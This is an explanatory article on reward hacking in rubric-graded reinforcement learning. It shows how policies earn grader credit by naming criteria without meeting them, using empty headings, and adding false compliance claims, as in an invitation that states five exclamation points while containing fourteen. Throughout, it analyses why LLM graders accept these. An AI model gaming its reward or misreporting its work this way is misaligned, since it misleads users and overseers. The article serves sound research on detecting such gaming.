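# Keyword mention and surface compliance in models trained on rubric rewards

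## What does it mean to mention a criterion without meeting it?

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model, called the policy, writes answers that are scored, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Since 2025, many developers have based the score on a rubric, a list of criteria usually written for a single prompt. A second language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets. The policy can raise its score by doing what the criteria call for, but also by writing an answer that has the words or form a criterion calls for and lacks the substance. This is called mention without fulfillment. For example, an answer might name a required concept but say nothing more about it, or have a heading where an explanation should be.

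### Why open-ended tasks need a grader

In mathematics and programming, a program can score a model's output by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with many of the recent gains in language models. This method works only where a program can check the outcome.

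Much of what people ask of a language model falls outside that range. If a patient asks whether two medicines go together, a reply can't be graded against a reference text, because two excellent replies may not share a sentence. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and sound reasoning among the qualities that such a reply needs all at once. The older solution is a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that reward models need many comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. A preference also doesn't show whether the winning answer was safer or only better laid out.

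A rubric is a written list of the reasons for a score. Evaluators were the first to use rubrics. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, scores answers in 5,000 medical conversations against criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. In July 2025, two groups used rubrics like these to train models. One of them, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, trained 7-billion-parameter models on roughly 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They reported relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench over training with a grader that gave a plain rating without seeing a rubric. Anthropic had already trained models on written principles in 2022 with Constitutional AI, but it used the same list for every prompt.

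Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, built 130,000 checklists of yes/no questions from real users' instructions. A grader scores an answer from 0 to 100 on each question, and a program also checks the answer where code can verify the requirement. The weighted average of these scores determines which of two answers is better, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. In their first experiments, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. The group interpreted this as a sign of reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score in ways that defeat the score's purpose.

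Developers now use rubrics even where a mechanical check exists. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a rubric can give some information about the reasoning behind an answer, which a right-or-wrong reward does not.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write their rubrics. Given each question and a reference answer, the model produced a list of weighted criteria, 7.5 per question on average. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The rubric gives five points for applying the right formula, which yields 780 milliequivalents, five for recommending about 150 to start, four for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and two for mentioning that his laboratory values indicate severe acidosis. Applying,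 recommending, explaining and mentioning take different amounts of work, and the rubric's wording distinguishes them, but whether the reward reflects those differences depends on the grader.

Mahmoud and colleagues print their grading template in full. The grader receives the user's prompt, the answer and all the criteria in one message, and returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion. It may mark a compound criterion, one with several parts, true only if every part holds. During training, the policy receives only the user's prompt, not the rubric.

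The verdicts then become one number, the rubric reward:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the grader marks that criterion as met and 0 otherwise. R, which runs from 0 to 1, is the weighted share of criteria marked as met. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the verifiable reward used in mathematics is a special case with a single criterion that a program checks. R depends on the answer only through the grader's verdicts, so if the grader marks an explanation as present, the reward is the same whether or not the explanation is there.

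*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that the weighted share is the most common form, but the grader can instead read the whole rubric and give the answer one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues tried both and got their best results with the overall rating. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers also compared the two and chose the overall rating.

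The formula gets a little more complicated when a rubric gives negative weight to something an answer should avoid, such as an invented dosage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts these penalties from the points earned, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for each penalty avoided and divide by the sum of all weights, ignoring their signs. An answer that says almost nothing scores higher under the second method, because it gets credit for avoiding every penalty.

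The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers from the policy (16 in the runs of Gunjal and colleagues), scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the policy to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

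Training depends only on how answers compare within the group, so the two ways of handling penalties have the same effect, except where scores are cut off at 0 or 1. One scale is a stretched and shifted copy of the other, and the subtraction and division remove the difference. For the same reason, an answer can be reinforced without being good, as long as it scores higher than the policy's other attempts at the same prompt.

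### Three forms

The simplest form is the bare keyword, where an answer names the required concept but does nothing with it. For example, "partial correction" may appear in a list of considerations with no reason given for correcting only part. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the effect on reward by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Adding the name of a concrete item, with no analysis, raised the rubric reward by 7.3 points, while a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed it by about one point. Naming only the general topic did not raise it. The test doesn't show whether the grader was wrong to reward the specific names, since some of the criteria may have required only the name.

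In the second form, the answer gives every criterion a sentence that repeats its wording: it is important to understand why the first dose is only partial, it is important to consider the patient's weight, and so on. A policy can do this without seeing the rubric, because a prompt reveals much of what its rubric will contain. Many criteria also recur. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, note that large training sets contain many generic criteria, such as "uses clear language", that appear in prompt after prompt. A sentence that satisfies one of those earns credit on thousands of prompts, and a policy can learn it by trial and error.

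The third form is the token section, a heading followed by a line or two saying only that the topic matters. Yang and colleagues describe something similar in answers from late in their training runs, which consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists that satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. One answer can combine all of these forms, with a keyword for a heading and an echo underneath.

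Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list other tricks that work on language-model graders, namely sycophancy, self-praise and exploiting a bias toward long answers. Self-praise is meant to improve the grader's general impression, whereas a keyword or a token section targets one criterion. Length is harder to separate from keyword mention, because an answer that touches on thirty criteria will be long. Still, a long answer may meet every criterion, and a bare keyword may take up only two words.

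### A worked example

In this invented example, a user writes that they take warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and that a doctor has just prescribed them an antibiotic. They ask what to watch out for. The rubric has four criteria with a total weight of 12, and one concerns the INR, a blood test that shows how long blood takes to clot.

Answer A explains that the antibiotic slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, so more of the drug stays in the blood and a bleed is harder to stop. It tells the user to ask for an INR test within a few days and to call the prescriber before the first dose. It lists no warning signs.

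Answer B has four headings. The line under "Bleeding risk" is "Antibiotics and warfarin can interact, which may affect bleeding." The line under "Warning signs" is "Be alert to any warning signs." The "INR monitoring" heading is followed by "INR monitoring is important during treatment," and "Your prescriber" is followed by "Call your prescriber to discuss your medicines."

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B, strict grader | Answer B, lenient grader |
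|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the antibiotic raises bleeding risk | 5 | met | not met | met |
| Lists three warning signs | 3 | not met | not met | met |
| Names INR monitoring | 2 | met | met | met |
| Advises calling the prescriber | 2 | met | met | met |
| Rubric reward | 12 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 12/12 = 1.00 |

The lenient grader gives Answer B eight points that it did not earn. B says that the drugs interact but not why, and it lists no warning signs. This is false credit, which occurs when the grader used in training marks a criterion as met but stronger graders, which play no part in the reward, reject it. Mahmoud and colleagues measure it by sending the same answers and rubrics to three frontier models and counting a verdict as wrong only if all three reject it. GPT-4o-mini, a common cheap choice of grader, wrongly credited about a fifth of science criteria when compared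 with the panel's majority verdict. The panel can also be wrong. Its members agree with medical and science experts roughly as well as experts agree with one another, but the method misses any leniency that they share with the training grader.

The other four points involve no error. The third criterion reads "names INR monitoring", and Answer B names it. Answer B also tells the user to call the prescriber, as the fourth requires. These are presence criteria, which an answer meets just by including the required item. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, criteria of this broad kind carry about 90% of the weight. The mention may even be useful, since a user who has never heard of the INR now has a term to take to the pharmacist. But the rubric's writer probably wanted more than a mention, and the criterion as written does not require it.

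The same text can meet one criterion and only mention another, so a grader has to read both the criterion and the answer. If the third criterion read "says when the next INR test should take place and what a high result means", Answer B would fail it, and a lenient grader that passed it anyway would be giving false credit. Some criteria are also borderline because words like "explains" are a matter of degree. Two careful readers could disagree over an answer that said only "the antibiotic makes warfarin stronger".

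The distinction matters because the two faults need different repairs. A stricter grader can lower Answer B's score from 1.00 to 0.33, but no further. Removing the remaining four points requires rewriting the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly distinguish grader failures from limits in the rubric's design. Their second category includes criteria that a mention is enough to meet, but also faults that no criterion covers, such as padding or a false statement on a side issue.

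In training, the first repair determines whether the policy moves toward A or B. If the GRPO group contained only A and B, the lenient grader would score B above the group average, and the update would favor B over A, the answer that explains the danger. The strict grader would reverse this. But if the group also contains a third answer that mentions none of the four items and scores 0, B scores higher than that answer under either grader.

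## What do such answers look like in trained models?

Answer B, the warfarin reply with four headings, is a made-up example. Real answers are messier. One group publishes whole answers from its training runs, while others describe theirs in a sentence or two or report only a length and a verdict.

One way to sort these cases is to remove a passage from the answer and check which criterion would lose its credit. If the passage has the words or form but not the substance, it is mention without fulfillment. If it only describes to the grader how good the answer is, it is self-praise. If it has substance that the user had no use for, the problem is length.

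### Empty sections and lists

The most extreme answers come from Yang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on medical and science rubrics. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. On science prompts, every late answer from the policy trained in the ordinary way ran until it hit the length limit. The paper describes these answers in two sentences and prints none of them, so readers can't tell what was under the headers.

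It does print two of the training rubrics, which suggest what the headers were for. One is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. The question can be answered in a line or two, but the rubric has 16 criteria. One requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that states two particular facts. Another requires a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors linking skeletal growth to the risk. An answer with the title but not the facts fails the first criterion, and an empty list fails the second, so a grader that passes either is giving false credit.

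The other rubric, for a question about rolling a die, has a criterion that asks for at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings in a logical order, and headings alone nearly meet it. The same scaffolding can therefore earn false credit from one criterion and legitimate credit from another. Yang and colleagues write that the scaffolding satisfied the structural criteria, which suggests that some of the credit was legitimate, but they don't separate the two kinds of credit.

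It is harder to tell whether the reward caused the answers that ran to the length limit. Each extra section is another chance to meet a criterion, so the reward could favor length. But language models also fall into loops without being rewarded for it, and a model stuck in a loop would repeat its headers too. Yang and colleagues trained other policies on a reward that left out a random part of each rubric at every step, and these policies' answers stayed more varied. On science prompts, the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its choice of the next word, averaged 0.347 in one such run and 0.295 in the ordinary one. A fixed rubric therefore seems to be at least part of the cause.

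The same comparison hints at what the templates lacked. At step 600, a stronger judge checked science answers from both policies against criteria that called for a comparison. It passed the ordinary policy on 42% of them and the policy trained with about half of each rubric left out on 56%. For criteria that called for an example, the difference was only four points. An example is easy to add to a list, whereas a comparison requires the answer to say something about two things at once.

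The overviews that Viswanathan and colleagues got instead of responses are another example of surface compliance. An overview of a letter names its parts without writing any of them.

### Bare keywords and half-made points

Evidence of bare keyword mention in trained models is mostly indirect and comes from the grader's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from their four main training runs. They had GPT-5.4 write one sentence on what had gone wrong in each, based on the rubric text, the training grader's reason for passing the criterion and the three reference graders' reasons for rejecting it. They then clustered those sentences.

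The clusters describe grading errors, but they also show roughly what the answers were like. In one cluster, the grader checked only whether the answer was on the right broad topic, and the answer lacked the precise claim. In another, the answer made the main claim but left out the reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion also required. Both fit the pattern of mention without fulfillment. An answer that said only "partial correction" would fall into the second cluster.

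Other clusters of false credits fit the pattern of keyword mention less well. Sometimes the grader inferred a claim that the answer never stated, and such an answer may not contain the criterion's words at all. Sometimes a criterion asked for two things and the answer properly supplied only one. A count of false credits therefore includes both keyword mentions and other kinds of error.

### Claims of compliance

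He, Li and colleagues (2025) give the fullest examples in *AdvancedIF*. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions with many requirements, such as a request that sets the tone, length and layout. Their reward was stricter than the weighted share, since an answer earned 1 if the grader passed every criterion and 0 otherwise.

Early in the work, the model began adding self-praise such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" No criterion checked for these lines, but they bear on the overall verdict, which the grader was instructed to give in a field stating whether the answer satisfied all requirements.

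The answers in the paper's appendix are more mixed. In one, the user wants an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party for a four-year-old. It must use only five exclamation points and end with a riddle whose answer is how to RSVP. A policy trained against an off-the-shelf Maverick grader writes an invitation with fourteen exclamation points, then adds "Total of 5 exclamation points used". It then rewrites the invitation, writes "Final rewritten response" and starts again. The printed text has four full copies and the beginning of a fifth, and each of the three complete rewrites has ten exclamation points.

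The line about five exclamation points names a single requirement, though it looks like self-praise. Removing it could lose credit only on the exclamation-point criterion, which the invitation does not meet. The line is therefore a clear case of mentioning a requirement without fulfilling it. Under an all-or-nothing reward, such a line could make a large difference, because an answer that fails one criterion gets no credit.

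The riddle has a similar fault. It describes a treasure-hoarding dragon whose name starts with T, then gives the answer as "Text", followed by a phone number. Nothing in the clues leads to texting. The passage has the form of a riddle and the right kind of answer, so a grader that checks for those two things would pass it.

He and colleagues present this answer as a case of the policy exploiting a weak grader, but some of the rewriting looks like honest editing. The user wanted "dragon" in capitals everywhere except the first paragraph. The first copy gets this wrong and the later ones correct it, and the number of exclamation points falls from fourteen to ten. Maverick has no separate space to reason before it answers, so any revising it does appears in the answer. Both explanations can be true, since a reward that doesn't penalize visible drafts gives the policy no incentive to hide them.

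For contrast, the paper prints an invitation from a policy trained against a grader that the group had tuned on human judgments. It is a single clean copy, and its riddle does lead to its answer, email. Better grading removed the false claim but not the underlying failure, as the invitation contains ten exclamation points.

The second example is a request for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The policy follows each joke with a note in brackets, such as "This joke mentions the number 5 and incorporates a vegetable". These notes echo the instructions, but most of them are true, so they aren't cases of mention without fulfillment. They are still clutter that a teacher would have to delete.

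In the summary at the end, the share of jokes involving fruit or vegetables is given as about half, but in the answer's own notes it is four out of five. One of the "jokes" is a question about what number you can count to on one hand, with the answer "You can count to 5!", which is correct but not a joke. The policy then prints the whole set twice more and starts on it again.

He and colleagues got cleaner jokes by adding two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as long self-evaluations and one requiring that the last sentence not be cut off. The second criterion suggests that some of their answers had been reaching the length limit, like the late science answers of Yang and colleagues. The cleaner set has no notes or claims, but all five jokes include a fruit or vegetable, which is further from half than before.

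He and colleagues give no rate for these behaviors, and they chose the printed answers to illustrate a point, so the examples can't show how common the behavior was. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also reports self-praise, but that study produced it on purpose by mixing the scores of a sound grader with those of one that the researchers had biased toward self-praise. This shows that a policy will learn self-praise when the reward favors it. He and colleagues saw it appear without anyone having deliberately induced it.

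### Buried advice and long answers

The two clinical cases in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* come from policies rewarded for the weighted share of medical criteria their answers met. Much of the text in these cases is probably real advice. In one, the user needs an ambulance, but the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters (about 350 words).

By this test, the grader is clearly right to give credit for a criterion such as "tells the user to call emergency services", because the instruction does what the criterion asks and the answer would lose the credit without it. The problem is where the instruction appears, and the paper notes that no criterion forbids burying the decision under material nobody requested.

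*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about disclaimers in describing experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. One safety criterion in those experiments requires the response to advise the user "to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action". A stock line at the end of every answer meets this criterion, even if the answer shows no thought about the risk in the particular case. Again, the credit is legitimate, but the rubric requires too little. The survey describes this as something a policy can do, which is weaker evidence than an actual answer from a trained model that did it.

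In the other clinical case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The policy replies with 10,890 characters, or around 1,800 words. Physicians had written two criteria for this conversation, which the researchers kept out of training. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that the answer met neither. The first requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency but without alarm, and the emergency referral not to be "overly verbose, unclear, or indirect". The second requires the answer either to ask for the missing facts that decide whether this is an emergency, such as the baby's age, or to give advice for each of the likely situations.

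Length could explain the first failure, since a referral is easy to lose in 1,800 words. Length alone can't explain the second, because a long answer has plenty of room to ask how old the baby is. The answer may have noted that age matters without saying what to do at each age, which would be mention without fulfillment, or it may never have raised the subject, which would be a plain omission. The paper reports the length and the verdicts for this case, which aren't enough to tell which happened.

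Other results in the paper also suggest that length is not the whole explanation. Halving the maximum answer length during training made the answers 42% shorter but did not meaningfully improve their scores on the physicians' criteria. Another policy was trained on the same criteria in groups, where a group counts only if every criterion in it is met. Its answer to the five-word fever question met both criteria but was still long, at 5,277 characters.

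The fever answer was also typical of its kind. After training, the medical policy with 4 billion parameters averaged about 11,700 characters per answer, up from 3,000. The training rubrics help explain the increase. One rubric, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria. It gives eight points for stating that the pain came after a car accident, which the user had already said, and ten for listing concrete warning signs.

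The extra text can be empty or substantive. In the editing test that measured the gain from a bare name, adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points, about three times as much as adding a bare name. This suggests that the long clinical answers contain a good deal of sound but unneeded advice, along with some bare names.

The science answers in the same study lean further that way. Their rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, and many required something substantial, such as a derivation. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 edited answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's science answers to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs, but almost none of the answers it preferred passed a separate check for repetition and unhelpful material. GPT-5.6-luna, a second judge, mostly preferred the untrained model. By the test above, the problem with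 these answers is their length.

The science policies that Yang and colleagues trained ended up producing headers and placeholder lists instead. Their rubrics averaged about 27 criteria, at least some of which required headings. This difference in criteria could explain the different outcomes, since a heading can't satisfy a criterion that requires a derivation. But the two studies also used different graders, and Yang and colleagues trained for at least twice as many steps, so the rubrics may not fully explain the results.

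## Why do LLM graders give credit for a mention?

An empty section or a bare keyword earns points only if the grader accepts it, and graders differ widely in how often they do. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published an experiment that changed only the grader. It is the fullest source on the kinds of errors these graders make, though it covers less about why they make them.

### One policy, two graders

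The group used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, going through the set five times. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection in which language models wrote the criteria from reference answers. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for one run, and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger OpenAI model with open weights that costs much more to run, supplied it for the other.

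The three reference graders, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, come from different companies, so they are less likely to share a blind spot. They scored the policy's answers with the same rubrics, instructions and scoring formula as the training grader, so any gap between their scores and the training grader's must come from how the graders apply the criteria.

Every 25 training steps, the group graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts per subject and looked at the criteria that had gained credit since the previous check. All 53,447 false credits come from these new credits, so a criterion that lost its credit and regained it could be counted more than once. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B.

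### Six ways to pass an unmet criterion

The group clustered GPT-5.4's one-sentence diagnoses of the false credits into three types, each with two sub-types. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned every case to one of them. In partial compound errors (36.0%), the criterion has several parts and the grader gives credit when the answer meets only some of them. In errors that treat the implicit as explicit (34.6%), the grader credits something the answer leaves out. In imprecise verification (29.4%), the grader checks at the wrong level of detail.

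The table applies the sub-types to the warfarin question. Three rows use criteria from the invented rubric, and the other three use variants of them. The two approximate shares come from subtraction.

| Type | Sub-type | Share | Criterion | Text that a lenient grader passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | Missing conjunct | 32.9% | Says when the next INR test should take place and what a high result means | "Ask for an INR test within a few days." |
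| Partial compound | Incomplete enumeration | about 3% | Lists three warning signs | "Be alert to any warning signs." |
| Implicit as explicit | Inferred content | 17.9% | States that the antibiotic can raise the INR | "INR monitoring is important during treatment." |
| Implicit as explicit | Missing supporting element | 16.6% | Explains why the antibiotic raises bleeding risk | "Antibiotics and warfarin can interact, which may affect bleeding." |
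| Imprecise verification | Concept substitution | about 8% | Names INR monitoring | "Ask for a platelet count." |
| Imprecise verification | Topical alignment | 21.1% | States that the antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin | "Antibiotics and warfarin can interact, which may affect bleeding." |

One sentence from Answer B appears in two rows. It is classified as a missing supporting element when the criterion asks for a reason, and as a topical alignment error when the criterion asks for a particular fact. These categories are hard to separate here because the fact is the reason, so someone else might well have classified the cases differently.

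Three sub-types of false credit fit the pattern of mentioning a requirement without meeting it: topical alignment, missing supporting elements and incomplete enumeration. Together they make up about 41% of the false credits. Some missing conjuncts might also fit, but the categories don't record whether an answer mentioned the missing half in passing.

The mix of error types hardly changed with the grader, the subject or the stage of training. GPT-OSS-120B made far fewer errors than GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general limit of rubric grading rather than the weaknesses of one model.

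The mix of errors may also come from the rubrics. Both graders used the same criteria, and if many of these have two parts, any grader that makes mistakes will often do so by missing one part.

The sorting could also have made real differences look smaller. GPT-5.4 wrote its diagnoses without seeing the answers, and as one of the three reference graders it had already rejected every credit it diagnosed. Its instructions were to name the structural requirement that the training grader had failed to enforce and to leave out the subject matter. If a grader passed an answer because the grader lacked knowledge of pharmacology, the diagnosis would still name a structural requirement, so the categories can't show how many false credits come from missing knowledge.

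### Do weak graders lean toward credit?

Before training, the group compared candidate graders' verdicts with the majority verdict of the reference graders on the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. Each figure in the table is a share of all verdicts, so the agreement rate is 100% minus the two error rates.

| Grader | Medical: wrongly met | Medical: wrongly not met | Science: wrongly met | Science: wrongly not met |
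|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Every grader in the table wrongly credits more criteria than it wrongly rejects, and in science GPT-4o-mini wrongly credits more than four times as many as it wrongly rejects. Qwen3-30B-A3B rejects almost no criteria that the reference graders accept, but it accepts many that they reject.

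These figures overstate the lean toward giving credit, though, because an untrained 7-billion-parameter model fails most criteria. The reference graders gave its answers only about 25% of the available points in medicine and 30% in science. Most verdicts therefore concern unmet criteria, where the only possible mistake is to give credit.

A rough correction is to assume that the answers met 30% of the criteria. GPT-4o-mini then passed about 28% of the unmet science criteria and failed about 15% of the met ones, so it clearly leaned toward giving credit. In medicine, the same assumption gives about 15% and 23%, so it was, if anything, more likely to fail a met criterion than to pass an unmet one. The two medical rates would be equal if the answers had met 40% of the criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B leaned toward giving credit on any plausible assumption, since it passed about half of the unmet medical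 criteria.

So GPT-4o-mini is lenient in science, while in medicine its main fault is unreliability. A policy can exploit either fault, and false credits from GPT-4o-mini increased during training in both subjects.

### The grading instructions

The most common grading error is giving credit when part of a compound criterion is missing, even though Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the grader that every part must hold. The instructions are an obvious possible cause, since the researchers wrote them and could change them, but they may not fully explain the error.

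Asking the grader for reasons doesn't prevent the error either, because its explanation can point to the keyword. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal exam answers, notes the same problem with graders that must quote the text they rely on. The quotation shows where the passage is without showing that it meets the criterion.

One instruction does favor a bare mention. If a criterion contains "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer need not cover every example listed. In the group's example, an answer that mentions only LED bulbs meets a criterion about ways to save electricity at home, such as lowering the thermostat, using LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices. Under this rule, mentioning black stools alone could meet a warfarin criterion that read "lists warning signs such as black stools, nosebleeds and unusual bruising".

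The rule makes sense for real examples, but rubric writers also use "including" for things they require. If a criterion reads "explains the interaction, including its effect on the INR", the rule can make the effect on the INR optional. A policy then earns credit for less than the writer wanted, even though the grader followed its instructions.

That makes the rule a poor explanation of false credit, because the reference graders follow it too and would also pass the LED answer, so the case would never be counted. A weak grader could still do harm by stretching the rule to criteria that contain none of those words. If it treated three required warning signs as three examples, it would produce incomplete enumeration errors, which are only about 3% of the total. Treating any list of requirements as optional would produce missing conjunct errors, which are a third of the total. The data can't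 separate this habit from ordinary carelessness, but grading the same answers again without the rule would test for it.

Graders may also give credit for a mention because they judge many criteria at once and check each one less closely. The rubrics that the group classified have about 26 criteria each. The group tested this explanation on a separate set of answers that medical experts had already marked. Grading each criterion in its own call changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

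This is evidence against the explanation, but it is weaker than it sounds. On those medical answers, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on a measure that weights recognizing passes and recognizing failures equally. The weak and strong graders differed by only about 4 points, so a change of nearly 1.5 would not be trivial. A small net change could also hide a drop in false credits and a matching rise in credit wrongly denied. The answers also came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against these graders. Separate calls might have a different effect on answers full of headings and half-made points.

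GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader, agreed with the medical experts about as well as the reference graders did, which scored between 79.7 and 80.9. A human expert might therefore have sided with it in some of the cases counted as false credits.

### The wording of the criterion

If a grader relied partly on the criterion itself, it could pass a weak answer because the criterion looks like one that answers usually meet. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how far verdicts depend on the criterion alone. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grade answers from four models against about 43,000 of the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. They then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the answer. It scored 80% to 88% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

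A perfect grader could produce the same result, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Most medical answers advise seeing a doctor, but few give an exact dose. A classifier that learned this would correctly predict many verdicts, even from a grader that made no mistakes.

The group therefore held the criterion fixed and changed the answer. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote one answer to meet the criterion and one to violate it. The grader passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of cases. It passed both in 21.7%, failed both in 22.7%, and passed only the violating answer in 17.8%. Overall, it passed 59% of the answers written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it.

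The second number is a high rate of false credit if the answers were written as intended. The researchers inspected the answers, but the many reversed pairs suggest that the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote them sometimes failed to meet or violate a criterion when asked.

Bagaria and colleagues also reversed the criterion while keeping the answer the same, and the grader mostly stuck to "not met". This happened with 82% of the answers from one model, Gemma, and 65% of those from another, Llama. They count these as failures to respond to the criterion, but many of the verdicts could be correct. An answer that never mentions the prescriber fails both "advises calling the prescriber" and "advises against calling the prescriber". Either way, these verdicts don't show leniency, because the grader gave no credit.

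Together, the tests show that one small grader's verdicts depend only loosely on the answer being graded. They don't show that the grader rewards mentions in particular, and the group does not claim that the wording of the criteria causes the verdicts.

### Matching words

Search engine researchers have tested word matching more directly. They use language models to label how well a passage answers a query, which is similar to grading an answer against a single criterion. Inserting the query's words into a useless passage shows how much the words alone affect the label.

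In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) ran this test in 2024 on nine models, including GPT-4. The models labeled passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Each test passage consisted of 100 words drawn at random from a collection of English texts, with the query inserted somewhere in the middle. When a short prompt asked only for a number, GPT-4 labeled about 26% of these nonsense passages perfectly relevant. Prompts that asked for an explanation or broke the judgment into steps reduced the errors. GPT-4o, the newer model, made these errors much less often.

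When the group inserted the query into real passages on the wrong subject, the models made more mistakes but milder ones, and GPT-4 mostly raised its label from 0 to 1. This setup is closer to rubric grading, because a policy's answer is fluent and roughly on topic. But a yes/no criterion has no equivalent of a 1, so a grader that sees some relevance must give full credit or none.

Adding praise to the passages worked less well than adding keywords. The group added a sentence claiming that the passage was "dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer", which is similar to the claims of compliance that He and colleagues saw in their policy's answers. Even with this sentence, nearly all the larger models gave the nonsense passages a 0.

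Several models in the study agreed with human labels about as well as people agree with one another, but the inserted words still misled them. The short prompt did well on agreement but badly on the insertion tests. Mahmoud and colleagues rated their candidate graders by agreement on answers from an untrained policy. This may miss a weakness that appears only when a policy starts to exploit it.

Later work partly supports the finding. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For the query "do goldfish grow", one of the inserted sentences contained both keywords but only said that they appeared together as an example of word grouping. Inserting sentences like this raised the labels the models gave irrelevant passages, although Qwen-3-8B's labels mostly stayed at 0.

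The models also tended to give a passage a lower label after the group shortened it without changing its meaning. If rubric graders behave the same way, a short answer that meets a criterion may be at a disadvantage against a long one that discusses the topic without meeting the criterion. The models were about as confident when wrong as when right, so a developer couldn't find the wrong verdicts by looking for low confidence.

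*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) had models label whole documents and found no strong connection between their false positives and the presence of the query's words. This suggests that the words cause few of a model's everyday mistakes, although insertion tests, which add the words to text that lacked them, show that they can mislead it. The two results may be compatible because a search engine tends to return documents that contain the query's words. Relevant and irrelevant documents in a test collection may therefore both be full of them, and the words then can't explain why a model gets one document wrong and another right.

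Individual cases show the same error outside search. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) examined models that choose papers for literature reviews. One model accepted a plainly out-of-scope study of how people manage type 1 diabetes, apparently because the abstract mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin. In another review, a model accepted a paper on hardware testing despite an explicit rule against such papers. The study presents these as examples and does not report how common they are.

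None of these experiments used a rubric. The closest rubric test, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, added bare names to answers, but it can't separate false credit from legitimate credit. The experiments show that word matching misleads language models, especially small and older ones, when they judge relevance. It probably also causes false credit on rubrics, but this hasn't been measured.

### What the grader can work out for itself

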